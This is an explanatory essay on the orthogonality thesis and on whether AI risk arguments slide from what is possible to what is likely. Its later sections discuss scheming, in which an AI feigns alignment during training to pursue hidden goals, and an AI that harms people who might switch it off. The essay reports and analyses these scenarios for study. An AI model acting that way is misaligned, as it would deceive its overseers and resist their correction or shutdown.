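# The motte-and-bailey charge against AI risk arguments based on the orthogonality thesis

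## What is the orthogonality thesis, and what is a motte-and-bailey?

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that it is possible for an agent to be extremely intelligent and want almost anything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and it has since become a standard step in arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous. Many critics accept the thesis as Bostrom stated it but object to how people use it. They accuse those who warn of AI catastrophe of a motte-and-bailey, which means defending a mild claim when someone objects and relying on a much stronger one the rest of the time.

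### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have "more or less any final goal". A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. He suggests picturing intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, which are orthogonal in the geometrical sense of being at right angles. Nearly every point on the graph represents a possible agent. He allows a few exceptions, such as a mind too simple to store a complicated goal.

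Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which doesn't imply wisdom or decency. He illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. Parfit thought the man irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that and argues only that the man may not be stupid. The man could plan well, for instance by booking all his dental work for Tuesdays. Bostrom treats moral truth the same way. Even if there are moral facts that would move anyone who fully grasped them, an agent might plan superbly but lack the faculty needed to grasp them. Someone who includes good judgement about ends in the meaning of "intelligent" could therefore reject Bostrom's thesis as worded and still agree with him about what machines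 might do.

The usual illustration is the paperclip maximizer, an AI whose only final goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. It reasons flawlessly, predicting the outcome of each available plan and carrying out the one that would result in the most paperclips. It might study human morality closely to help it predict people, and still have the same goal afterward. Bostrom also describes an AI that counts the grains of sand on Boracay and one that calculates digits of pi forever.

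A second thesis in the same paper, instrumental convergence, explains why such a machine would be dangerous. It holds that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means, such as survival and resources. A paperclip maximizer would have reason to harm people even without any hostility toward them, because they might switch it off and they use materials that could become paperclips. Bostrom presents the two theses together as pointing to potential dangers, but neither is an estimate of how probable those dangers are.

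### Four claims under one name

People who discuss orthogonality may have any of at least four claims in mind.

| Claim | What it amounts to | A plain example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possibility claim (the critics' "motte") | Highly intelligent agents with almost any final goal can exist. | A machine that outplans every government could exist and care only about paperclips. |
| Tractability claim | An agent pursuing a goal need be no harder to build or run than the goal itself is hard to achieve. | If people could work out how to make a billion paperclips for pay, a machine that simply wants paperclips needs no stranger design to do as well. |
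| Independence claim | Learning how intelligent an agent is tells you nothing, or almost nothing, about its goals. | You hear that this year's AI plans twice as well as last year's, and your guess about whether it cares for people stays where it was. |
| Likelihood claim (the critics' "bailey") | The AI systems people actually build will probably, or with substantial probability, have goals hostile or indifferent to human interests. | A company that sets out to build a helpful assistant will probably end up with a system that treats people as an obstacle. |

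Bostrom's formulation is the possibility claim. The tractability claim comes from *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment edited by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and others. The independence claim comes partly from the name. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* (2022), an Effective Altruism Forum post that brings the motte-and-bailey charge, points out that the most popular answers on a question-and-answer site for statisticians explain "orthogonal" as "not correlated". Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence*, a paper defending a version of the thesis, also introduces it as the idea that goals and intelligence levels "are independent of each other".

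The four claims are logically distinct. The possibility claim is that for nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal, at least one possible agent has both. The independence claim is that P(goal | intelligence) is equal or very nearly equal to P(goal), so learning an agent's intelligence changes the odds on each goal little or not at all. The possibility claim can be true even if the independence claim is false. For example, a seven-foot jockey could exist, but height is still excellent evidence about who rides racehorses for a living.

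The independence claim does not imply the likelihood claim either. Suppose developers almost always gave their systems the goals they intended, however intelligent the systems were. Intelligence would then be unrelated to goals, and most systems would be fine. Deriving the likelihood claim from independence requires a further premise about which goals are common. The likelihood claim might even be true because the independence claim was false, if greater intelligence tended to make goals more hostile. Tractability also does not imply likelihood, because people may rarely make something even when it is no harder to make than the alternative, just as bakeries rarely sell poisoned cakes.

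Writers use the phrase "strong orthogonality" for more than one of these claims. On Arbital, the "strong form" is the tractability claim. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong, starts from much the same definition but argues against the different idea that a crude goal picked up in training would survive while the system reflects on itself, improves itself and competes with rivals. That is a prediction about real systems, so it is much closer to the likelihood claim. The post explicitly grants that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible. Someone could accept every argument in it and still believe what Arbital calls the strong form.

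### Shackel's castle

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel coined the term "motte-and-bailey" in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005), an attack on postmodernist writing. In a motte-and-bailey castle, people wanted to live on the pleasant land (the bailey), but only a ditch protected it. Under heavy attack, the defenders withdrew to a dank, nearly impregnable stone tower on a mound (the motte), and they returned to the land when the attackers gave up. The bailey stands for a doctrine that its supporters want but can barely defend, and the motte stands for a dull one that they can defend easily.

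One of Shackel's examples is "morality is socially constructed". It sounds like radical relativism, but when pressed, the speaker turns out to mean only that societies shape people's beliefs about right and wrong, which is obviously true. Shackel calls an ambiguous sentence of this sort a Troll's Truism and treats it as the simplest case of a motte-and-bailey, though the pattern can also occur without ambiguity. He thinks the telltale sign is "systematic vacillation", in which supporters exploit the bold position, retreat from it when pressed, and reoccupy it later.

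Writing for the Oxford Uehiro Centre in 2014, Shackel corrected people who had begun to speak of a motte-and-bailey fallacy. A fallacy is an invalid argument, but a doctrine is a body of propositions, and its supporters can switch between its claims without ever making an argument. He added that such a doctrine makes fallacies easy to commit. The crudest is "Motte, therefore Bailey", which treats support for the modest claim as support for the bold one.

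Blogs made the term popular. Scott Alexander, who had already helped to spread it on his blog, restated the idea in Slate Star Codex's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014). In one of his examples, which is closely related to AI risk, people predict a "singularity" with certainty because the word just means a time when technology has become unimaginably different. They then use the same word for a specific scenario of runaway machine intelligence, which needs far more evidence. The following month Econlib (2014), an economics site, compared Shackel's term with an older quip by the philosopher John Searle about going "from the preposterous to the platitudinous and then back to the preposterous". According to an article from Heterodox Academy, an organisation concerned with open inquiry in universities, the pattern appears in debates on almost every important social issue. An internet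 forum for political argument is called The Motte.

### A working test

A charge this popular is easy to throw around, so it helps to have conditions that one can hold up against a particular speaker's words. The four below draw on Shackel's account, but the list is not his. A speaker is guilty of a motte-and-bailey if:

- (a) two claims of different strength share a name;
- (b) the speaker relies on the bolder one;
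- (c) under challenge the speaker defends only the modest one;
- (d) the speaker then resumes the bolder one without separate support.

The last three words of (d) matter a great deal. A researcher might defend the possibility claim to someone convinced that any very intelligent machine must be kind, and later argue that dangerous goals are also likely because of how developers train AI systems. She has moved from a modest claim to a bold one, but she has made an ordinary two-step argument, because she gave new support for the bold claim that critics can examine.

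Condition (d) also protects people who retreat to the weaker claim and stay with it. *Alex A's Shortform* suggests that the opponent's behavior prompts many apparent cases. If the opponent will treat any concession as a humiliation, a person who has overstated her case has a strong reason to insist that she only ever meant the weaker claim. This is less than candid, but if she never goes back to the stronger claim, she has in effect conceded the point.

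Conditions (c) and (d) concern what a speaker does after a challenge, so a single passage can usually establish (a) and (b) at most, unless the writer also raises and answers an objection in it. None of the four conditions requires intent. Shackel writes of dishonesty, but it seems quite possible to switch between the two claims without noticing, especially when they share a name.

Three lesser faults look like a motte-and-bailey but should be treated separately. The mildest is ambiguous wording. EA Forum's *Orthogonality thesis*, a short reference entry, defines the thesis as the view that intelligence and motivation "are not mutually interdependent", which a reader could easily take for the independence claim. The next sentence states the possibility claim. The two sentences don't match, but the entry neither relies on the independence claim nor retreats from it, so it satisfies only (a).

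Another error is to infer that something is likely because it is possible, as in "such a mind could exist, so we will probably build one." The conclusion doesn't follow. But someone who openly argues this and stands by it under questioning doesn't meet condition (c), because she is still defending the bold claim, though badly, and her critics can attack it directly. Arguing "Motte, therefore Bailey" can be part of a motte-and-bailey doctrine, but it can also be an isolated, honest mistake.

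Finally, even if a writer states the possibility claim with every necessary caveat, some readers will come away believing the likelihood claim. How much blame the writer deserves depends on how foreseeable the misunderstanding was and whether she did anything to correct it.

### Charging a group

The motte-and-bailey test is meant for a single speaker, but many different people warn about AI. Suppose a philosopher argues in a seminar only that a hostile superintelligence is possible, and a campaigner says on a podcast that one is nearly certain. Neither changes position, but together they may sound like one person switching between the motte and the bailey.

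In his post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, Shackel argues that a doctrine can still be criticised as a motte-and-bailey when different people hold the two claims. He thinks everyone who declares adherence to the doctrine is open to that criticism, including "true believers advancing the Bailey under the cover provided by others". He agrees that an accusation of fallacy would fail in this case, since things said by different people do not add up to one argument.

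This is partly right, but it assumes a common doctrine. People who profess the same creed can fairly be asked about all of it, but two people who both worry about AI have not professed the same doctrine if one of them has defined the orthogonality thesis as only a claim about possibility. To support the charge against a group, a critic would need some sign that the bold speakers use the modest speakers' claims to deflect criticism, such as a campaigner citing Bostrom's definition when asked for evidence of likelihood.

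On Slate Star Codex, Alexander describes "weak-manning", or attacking a real but unrepresentatively foolish opponent instead of the best one, as the mirror image of the motte-and-bailey. If a critic quotes only the most reckless campaigner and a defender answers only with the most careful philosopher, the defender can accuse the critic of weak-manning, the critic can respond with Shackel's complaint, and the exchange can continue indefinitely. Alexander advises dropping the disputed label and arguing about the specific proposition.

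Sometimes a bold claim spreads without anyone retreating to a weaker one. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse*, a LessWrong post, quotes an earlier essay on "hedge drift", in which people repeat a claim and gradually drop the caveats its originator attached. The essay suggests that some originators may welcome this, because the exciting version circulates while their caveats protect them from criticism. It argues that even those who don't welcome the drift have some duty to act if they can foresee it and could easily prevent it. That is closer to an accusation of negligence than to Shackel's accusation, and it needs different evidence about what the originator could have foreseen and what they did about it.

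*Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* also gives an example in which the likelihood claim is the motte instead of the bailey. The example comes from the debate over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. The motte there is the claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die, which is a very strong version of what critics of the orthogonality argument call the bailey. The baileys that worry people are further steps, such as a huge and opaque regulatory apparatus. "Motte" and "bailey" are therefore positions within a particular dispute, and an accuser has to specify which two claims are at issue. According to the post, Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI at their best avoid the manoeuvre, largely by stating openly that the bolder claim matters to them as well. A speaker who keeps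 defending the bolder claim when challenged does not meet condition (c), even if the claim is wrong.

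## What exactly do the critics allege?

The fullest version of the charge is in Sasha Cooper's *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, which addresses effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Many of them treat AI as a top priority. Cooper thinks they tend to slide between three claims: a motte, an "inner bailey" and an "outer bailey".

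### One motte and two baileys

The motte is the possibility claim. The inner bailey is that AI has a substantial chance of being unfriendly, and that caution is wise until people can be very confident it won't be. The outer bailey is that intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated, so alignment (getting an AI to have goals compatible with human interests) is extremely unlikely.

The inner bailey is therefore the milder half of the likelihood claim, the part qualified by "with substantial probability". The outer bailey combines the independence claim with a very strong likelihood claim. The scheme doesn't include the tractability claim.

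Cooper describes the inner bailey in two ways. In the post's summary, it is a claim about how likely unfriendly AI is. Further down, it is the view that people should not in practice expect a strong relationship between intelligence and final goals, a weaker version of the independence claim. This second claim could be true even if unfriendly AI were rare.

Cooper also spells out how someone gets from independence to near-certain disaster. The argument assumes that you can't infer an agent's motivations from its intelligence, and that only a tiny fraction of the enormous range of possible motivations is compatible with human existence. If a superintelligence's motivations were picked at random from that range, they would almost certainly not be compatible. But independence doesn't imply that the motivations are picked at random. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who is himself pessimistic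 about advanced AI, made this point in the comments. He accepts something like independence across all possible intelligent algorithms, but thinks it much less probable that an AI written by human programmers would have a uniformly random goal.

Cooper takes no position on how probable friendly AI is. To show that the question is open, Cooper lists nine scenarios in which intelligence and motivation would turn out to be closely related. In perhaps the most important one, according to Cooper, human-compatible motivations are about as easy to build as any others, and most AIs have them because nearly all developers want them. In another, a machine can't model social behaviour well without acquiring some real sense of social responsibility.

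Cooper partly blames the name. To many readers "orthogonal" suggests "uncorrelated", and it also suggests a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other. Goals have no natural order, so nobody can draw that graph without first choosing a standard to rank them by, such as friendliness to humans. Whether more intelligent agents rank higher on that standard is then a question of fact, which drawing the axes at right angles doesn't answer. In the LessWrong essay *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor finds the main ambiguity elsewhere in Bostrom's wording, in the phrase "could in principle". An agent may exist, in the mathematician's sense, for every combination of intelligence and goal, even if some combinations are far more natural and probable than others.

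Cooper thinks even the motte conflates two claims. One is that nobody knows of a proof or physical law that ties motivation tightly to intelligence, which is too obvious to need arguing. The other is that no such law exists, which could be false. Cooper points out that any given physical law would have looked wildly improbable to someone speculating about it long before its discovery.

A related complaint is that arguments for orthogonality refute only an extreme version of the opposing view. In *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, a discussion on Arbital, Anton Geraschenko agreed that "strong Inevitability" (roughly, the view that every advanced AI must end up with a certain kind of goal) was unreasonable, but objected that it was not the only alternative to orthogonality. Another would be a strong tendency towards certain goals, with exceptions. Cooper similarly reads Armstrong's paper as arguing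 only against the idea that all human-designed superintelligences would share a small set of goals.

Cooper's evidence that people actually make the slide comes mostly from conversations, along with two small polls that had conflicting results. Several effective altruists, on hearing Cooper's doubts about the level of risk from AI, replied by paraphrasing Bostrom's line about two orthogonal axes. That line is not an argument about probability, so it doesn't answer those doubts. The conversations come close to condition (c) of the working test, since the speakers met a challenge to the bold claim with the modest one. But the account is only Cooper's recollection, and it leaves out what the speakers said next, which condition (d) depends on.

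Cooper says that neither Bostrom's paper nor Armstrong's seems intended to mislead, and adds in the comments, "I'm not accusing anyone of wrongdoing". Cooper worries about the non-experts who make up most of the movement and decide where to donate, which grants to make and what careers to recommend. If they mistake a claim about possibility for one about high probability, they may give AI too much priority over other causes. Cooper thinks that any uncertainty justifies some concern about AI, but that the case for putting it first weakens as alignment looks more probable. Cooper therefore advises people to refer to the thesis "sparingly if at all", but allows that the arguments for it may help counter the complacent view that intelligent machines would obviously be moral.

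Byrnes replied that the motte is the orthogonality thesis itself. He agreed that "Orthogonality, therefore alignment is hard" is a bad argument, but said that well-known advocates all add other arguments and that he could not recall meeting anyone who treated orthogonality as the reason to worry about AI. Another commenter then said they had believed exactly that until reading Cooper's post. One reader is little evidence of how common the mistake is, but it does show that the mistake isn't confined to the people Cooper had argued with.

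### From possible to probable

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made a harsher version of the charge in 2024, after a recorded discussion with Lance Bush, a social psychologist and philosopher. She thinks the orthogonality thesis is trivially true under some definitions of "intelligence" and "goal", which she considers bad and unhelpful, and false under better ones.

Her reason for calling the thesis false applies mainly to the tractability claim. Current AI systems learn from data, and she argues that knowledge and skills are not neutral between goals. She says some goals are much harder to instil than others because the relevant training data is harder to find. A commenter who found the thesis obviously true replied that how competently an AI pursues a goal is a separate question from whether it tries to pursue that goal.

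The other half of Belrose's charge is that the case for doom infers probability from possibility. She finds this inference in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and says that Bostrom himself seems to be making a motte-and-bailey argument. She calls this damning because the book changed many people's careers, including her own. The bad inference alone wouldn't establish that Bostrom is making a motte-and-bailey argument. Belrose would also need evidence that he meets conditions (c) and (d).

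She adds that without the fallacy there would be little need to mention such a weak thesis. But a weak claim is worth stating if some people deny it, and even Cooper grants that people sometimes assume an intelligent machine would have to be moral.

The commenter who defended the thesis conceded to Belrose that a motte-and-bailey exists in practice, since people quote the thesis as though it implied that misalignment is likely and redefine it in various ways. He denied that this makes the thesis wrong, and he could not recall Bostrom or Yudkowsky making the move without further argument.

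The April 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, by the pseudonymous lumpenspace, makes this complaint about the paperclip maximizer. According to the essay, the example "does two jobs". It illustrates that intelligence does not guarantee human values, which the author accepts. It also slips in the assumption that a crude goal would stay fixed while the system reflected on itself without limit, which the author calls an "unwarranted sleight-of-hand".

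The essay calls the possibility claim "logical orthogonality" and the prediction that crude goals would last "empirical orthogonality". The author thinks competition would instead favour systems that value intelligence itself.

This bailey is narrower than the likelihood claim, which could be true even if the essay is entirely right about paperclips. An AI can be hostile or indifferent to people without wanting anything so simple. The essay agrees, doesn't promise friendliness, and allows that a real superintelligence might be utterly indifferent to human survival. It also takes seriously the danger from systems too crude to reflect on their goals. The essay says that arguments for doom "usually need" the systems people build to keep completely stupid goals, but that seems wrong. Under instrumental convergence, a machine that valued only its own intelligence would have the same reason to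 take resources from people as one that valued only paperclips.

The essay also doesn't quote anyone who uses the paperclip maximizer in the illegitimate way. One commenter asked who holds the view it attacks. A more sympathetic commenter described a familiar exchange in which someone suggests that an advanced AI would adopt a complex and interesting goal, and someone else answers "but orthogonality thesis!" That would be a misuse, because the first speaker made a prediction and the reply only concerns what is possible. When asked for a specific instance, this commenter didn't have one to hand and was advised to start collecting them.

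Some of the criticism concerned the essay's own wording. The essay sets out to refute the view that a superintelligence "should be expected" to keep a crude goal, but in a later note the author would be content if nobody thought such an agent "can" win control of the future with its goal intact. A commenter asked which of the two views the essay was about. The slip is awkward because the essay accuses others of confusing the possible with the expected. The same commenter suspected the author of also believing, without saying so, that a superintelligence not aligned with human values would be no bad thing, and wanted to argue against that claim even if the author would "retreat" into a motte when pressed.

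### Two senses of "intelligence"

An earlier accusation of equivocation has nothing to do with possibility and likelihood. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument for existential risk, which here means a risk of human extinction, as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
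3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

The two philosophers accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means general intelligence, roughly like that of humans but greater. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, which Bostrom describes as skill at finding means to an end. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

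The critics then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout the argument. If it means general intelligence, the second premise needs substantial new arguments. Humans can reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them, including on ethical grounds, so a mind that greatly exceeds humans in virtually every domain should be able to do so too.

Suppose instead that the intelligence in question is instrumental. Game-playing programs already have this to a superhuman degree and threaten nobody, because a chess program has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to start considering things like its electricity supply and the people who might switch it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that could consider those things would not also consider whether its goals were worth pursuing. They imagine a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo.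 They find it arbitrary that, on the standard account, this program could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, but never that some things matter more than winning at Go.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Häggström, a mathematician, agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, but he doubts that reflection would often change it. If a paperclip maximizer considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead, it needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and the one it has at that moment is the number of paperclips. Keeping the old goal is nearly always better by that standard.

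He allows exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip in sight unless the maximizer switched to preserving ecosystems, and offer to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it agreed. The maximizer would then rewrite its own goal, because that would lead to more paperclips.

On the Go machine, he answers that being able to consider a thought is different from being able to conclude that it is true. More intelligence makes it harder, for example, to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. If "negative utility" means fewer Go wins, the machine will correctly reject the claim that, all else being equal, killing all humans has negative utility. If it means less pleasure and more suffering, the machine may well accept the claim but still have no reason to care.

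This seems a good answer to the charge of equivocation. The ability to reflect on a goal doesn't imply that reflection will change it, and Müller and Cannon would need a separate argument for that. But Häggström admits that his reasoning is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal. The reasoning would largely fail if three contested philosophical views were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that any such agent that knows them must act on them. He calls this the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but cannot rule it out, so he treats it as lowering the probability of catastrophe, but not to zero.

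Cooper's complaint would apply to the three-line argument even if "intelligence" had a single meaning. The premise that any intelligence *can* go with any goals implies at most that an uncontrollable superintelligence might have deadly goals. The word "risk" makes that conclusion sound stronger than it is. Häggström says that by a risk he means a nonzero probability. He adds in a footnote that he does not mean a tiny one, and that he puts the probability of an AI-related existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 10%. A careless reader could take that figure for a result of the argument. Häggström bases it on reasons he gives at length in a separate book, so he doesn't meet condition (d), whether or not those reasons are good.

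### Who stands accused

Cooper's charge is against the effective altruism community, so the relevant evidence is how its members talk and what they believe. Cooper blames the language of two papers for encouraging the confusion but doesn't accuse their authors of dishonesty. Belrose accuses Bostrom by name, so her charge depends on what he wrote. The charge in the 2026 essay is against "the discourse", which makes it hard to confirm or answer. Müller and Cannon criticize only an argument, which they reconstructed themselves, so Häggström could reply without defending anyone's conduct.

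Cooper, Belrose and the 2026 essay agree that showing an agent is possible gives little or no reason to expect one like it. They disagree about the motte itself. The essay concedes it outright, Cooper thinks it could still turn out false, and Belrose rejects it on any definitions she considers useful. Doubting the argument doesn't commit a critic to thinking AI is safe. Müller and Cannon conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument for existential risk from superintelligence, but they warn that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

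## Can a claim about possible minds support a claim about likely ones?

Belrose's complaint about Bostrom, that he infers what is probable from what is possible, is partly a complaint about logic. Anyone can check the logic without first settling who made the mistake. Written out in full, the possibility claim is:

> For almost every final goal *g*, there is at least one possible agent that is highly intelligent and has *g* as its final goal.

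The likelihood claim is:

> P(misaligned | the way developers actually build AI) is high, or at least substantial.

The possibility claim contains no probabilities and doesn't mention developers. If every developer copied one harmless design from a textbook, the probability that a new AI is misaligned would be zero, though harmful designs would still be possible. If a government forced every developer to build paperclip maximizers, the probability would be one. The possibility claim is true in both cases and in every case between them, so someone who knows only that claim can't tell which case is ours. The claim rules out only the view that the probability must be zero because a misaligned superintelligence couldn't exist.

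A commenter on *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* used an example from Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who has criticised the older arguments for AI risk. Cars could in principle be given any goals, but this has "next to no bearing" on the goals they will have in the real world. A car that steers for the nearest pond is physically possible, but people expect not to be sold one, because they know something about car makers, customers and test tracks.

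The car example shows that something being possible doesn't make it likely, but it doesn't show that AI is like cars. Engineers decide what a steering system does and can take it apart, whereas developers of modern AI train a network on examples and rewards, then have to work out from its behaviour what they have made. Cooper reports that Garfinkel has also argued informally that human-compatible motivations may be about as easy to build as any others. Anyone reassured by the car example also needs an argument like this.

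Some pessimists state their claim in the conditional form. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, summarises their thesis as a prediction that AIs trained by methods like today's would have preferences very different from human ones. The reply objects that their arguments aren't rooted in evidence, which is different from objecting that they confuse the possible with the likely.

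### Why independence isn't enough either

Suppose the independence claim holds exactly:

> P(goal | high intelligence) = P(goal)

This equation relates two probabilities to each other but leaves both of them open. Here are two invented cases in which it holds.

In the first case, developers give their systems a benign goal 90% of the time, regardless of how intelligent the system is. The probability of a benign goal given high intelligence is therefore 90%, the same as the overall probability, and the probability of misalignment is 10%. That would be alarming if the systems were powerful, and it would probably satisfy the milder half of the likelihood claim. But the 10% comes from the assumed success rate, not from independence. Developers could succeed 99.9999% of the time at every level of intelligence, and goals would still be independent of intelligence.

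In the second case, there are 2<sup>100</sup> possible goals, of which 2<sup>40</sup> are benign. Each system gets one at random, with every goal equally likely, again regardless of intelligence. The probability of a benign goal is

> 2<sup>40</sup> / 2<sup>100</sup> = 2<sup>−60</sup>,

or about one in a billion billion.

The difference comes entirely from the even draw. The developers in the first case may face the same 2<sup>100</sup> options, but they aren't equally likely to pick each one.

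The population that the probabilities describe also matters. Cooper didn't see how to understand a statistical relationship across "the space of all possible intelligent algorithms" without imagining it filled with actual instances. Byrnes suggested taking all 2<sup>8,000,000</sup> possible one-megabyte programs, keeping the intelligent ones, and asking what properties they have. That set is well defined, but companies don't choose their products by sampling from it at random.

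The phrase "by default" can hide a switch from possible minds to likely ones. One commenter on Cooper's post said that orthogonality and instrumental convergence together make a case that AI is "by default not aligned", meaning that a random AI is probably not aligned. Another used "by default" to mean what will happen if AI development continues as usual, without a concerted effort to address existential risk. Development as usual includes everything developers already do to make their products behave as customers want. Someone who argues for the first reading and then concludes the second has assumed, without saying so, that developers are equally likely to build any possible AI.

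### What could justify an even draw?

Someone who knew nothing about which goal a system would have might assign each option the same probability before seeing any evidence. This is called a uniform prior. In the discussion of Cooper's post, one commenter defended uniform priors as fairly normal in theoretical computer science. The reply was that philosophers dispute whether a uniform prior represents complete ignorance, and that even if it does, nobody is completely ignorant here. For instance, programmers will want their systems to have certain motivations, and they won't want to be killed.

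In other words, those who give this reply accept the starting point and ask people to update from it. A modest amount of evidence can outweigh a very lopsided count. In the second invented case, suppose each round of training eliminates half of the remaining misaligned goals and none of the benign ones. After 60 rounds, there are about as many misaligned goals left as benign ones. After 70, a goal picked uniformly at random from those left is benign more than 99.9% of the time. The figure of 2<sup>−60</sup> should therefore frighten people only if training can't selectively remove the misaligned goals.

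A deeper objection is that equal probability has no definite meaning until someone decides what to count. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, raise this objection to the principle of indifference, the rule that every possible outcome should get equal probability when there is no reason to favour some of them. One standard puzzle they cite concerns a factory that makes cubes with sides up to 2 centimetres long. If every length is equally likely, half the cubes have sides shorter than 1 centimetre. If every volume is equally likely, only an eighth of them do, because a 1-centimetre cube has an eighth of the volume of a 2-centimetre cube. The principle gives no reason to count lengths instead of volumes.

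Goals raise the same problem. If we count the 2<sup>100</sup> goals one by one, the probability of a benign goal is 2<sup>−60</sup>, but if we count "benign" and "misaligned" as the two options, it is 1/2. The second count is obviously silly, but the principle of indifference doesn't explain why.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the principle is invalid in general. A commenter thought its problems were less serious, as long as people admit what they are doing. Someone can judge two outcomes equally probable and defend that judgement, but shouldn't claim to have assumed nothing. That seems right, and it means that a pessimist who treats all possible goals as equally likely has to explain why this is a good model of how AI systems get their goals.

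### Counting the goals that survive training

There is a better argument for expecting bad goals, and it grants that developers train their systems with care. It concerns scheming, in which an AI pretends during training to share its developers' aims while planning to pursue its own. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, set out the argument in a long report called *Scheming AIs*, and Belrose and Pope wrote their essay largely in response. It goes roughly as follows:

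1. Training rewards a system for how it behaves, whatever its reasons for behaving that way.
2. A system that has some long-term goal, and understands that it is in training, may behave well so that it can pursue the goal later.
3. Almost any long-term goal could give it this reason, whereas a system that behaves well sincerely needs a fairly specific goal.
4. So far more schemers than non-schemers would do well in training, and, other things equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

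This argument avoids the objection that training eliminates bad goals, because a competent schemer would pass every round of training. But it still assumes that if there are more possible schemers, we will probably get one. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, describes the general form, in which we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys and so should expect an X "absent any strong reason to expect Ys". Most of the disagreement is over whether training supplies a strong reason.

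Carlsmith preferred a "hazy" version of the argument to the strict one above. In the hazy version, there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He called this "not especially principled". According to a commenter on the essay, he said explicitly that indifference wasn't enough without further reasoning about how neural networks behave.

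Belrose and Pope answer both versions with a parody. A network overfits when it does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, for example by memorising the answers. A network that learns the real pattern must give specific answers on new examples, while one that overfits can give almost any answers. There are therefore "more" networks that overfit, and by the same reasoning training should nearly always produce one.

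They work this out for a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums. Training used 992 problems. About 10<sup>430,096,561</sup> ways of assigning sums to pairs get all 992 right, and the share of these that are right even half the time on new problems is too small for standard software to compute. Trained networks still learn to add. The parody also implies that larger networks, which can represent more bad functions, should do worse on new examples, but wider networks usually do better.

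They also cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do badly on new data. These "poisoned" networks got almost everything right on the training set but scored below 53% on a test where chance was 50%. Ordinary training, which repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors, reached 98.5% on the same test, even though it passed close to many of the bad networks. The experiment is a clear example of the gap between possible and likely, because bad networks exist near the good ones but ordinary training didn't produce them.

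### Hubinger's reply

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who has made counting arguments himself, objected in the comments on the essay that its reasoning was "mathematically unsound". He thought that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. He gave the example of fitting some points that lie on a straight line. A program could draw the line, or it could memorise each point and give any output elsewhere. Many different programs draw the same line, he said, so it is a mistake to count the line only once and conclude that memorising is more likely because there are many ways to do it.

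Suppose, for illustration, that every program is 100 bits long. Drawing the line takes 10 bits and the computer ignores the other 90, so 2<sup>90</sup> programs draw the line. Memorising the points takes 60 bits, which leaves 40 to determine what happens everywhere else, so 2<sup>40</sup> programs memorise. The memorisers behave in more varied ways, but programs that draw the line are 2<sup>50</sup> times as common because the simpler pattern leaves more bits free.

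If this is the right way to count, the parody fails. A proper counting argument correctly predicts that networks will learn real patterns, so the failure of the crude argument about overfitting is no evidence against a careful one about scheming. Belrose replied that the overfitting argument was meant to be unsound, and that the argument for scheming was just as bad. She also denied that a theory about program length was the proper formalism for neural networks. Hubinger said he was using it only because it was simple to reason about.

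They also disagreed about whether anyone had made the crude argument. Hubinger conceded that some people would, but said it wasn't his. A defender of the essay quoted a talk in which Hubinger had compared kinds of AI to religious figures. A "Christ" wants what its maker wants by nature, and a "Martin Luther" consults a text to find out what its maker wants. Hubinger had said there was essentially only one Christ, but several Luthers, since they could point to the text in different ways. His own line example implies that many programs could share one set of values, so the remark does sound like a count of behaviours. Another commenter answered that people who make these arguments talk about "bits" and "complexity", so they don't mean to count behaviours, though he also found the written versions very hand-wavy.

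Hubinger seems to be right about the parody, but his correction makes the case for scheming harder to make. Pointing out that schemers could have a huge variety of goals is no longer enough. Someone has to show that schemers take up more of the space of programs, or of whatever space training searches, and Hubinger said he had no "airtight mathematical argument" that deception is likely in neural networks.

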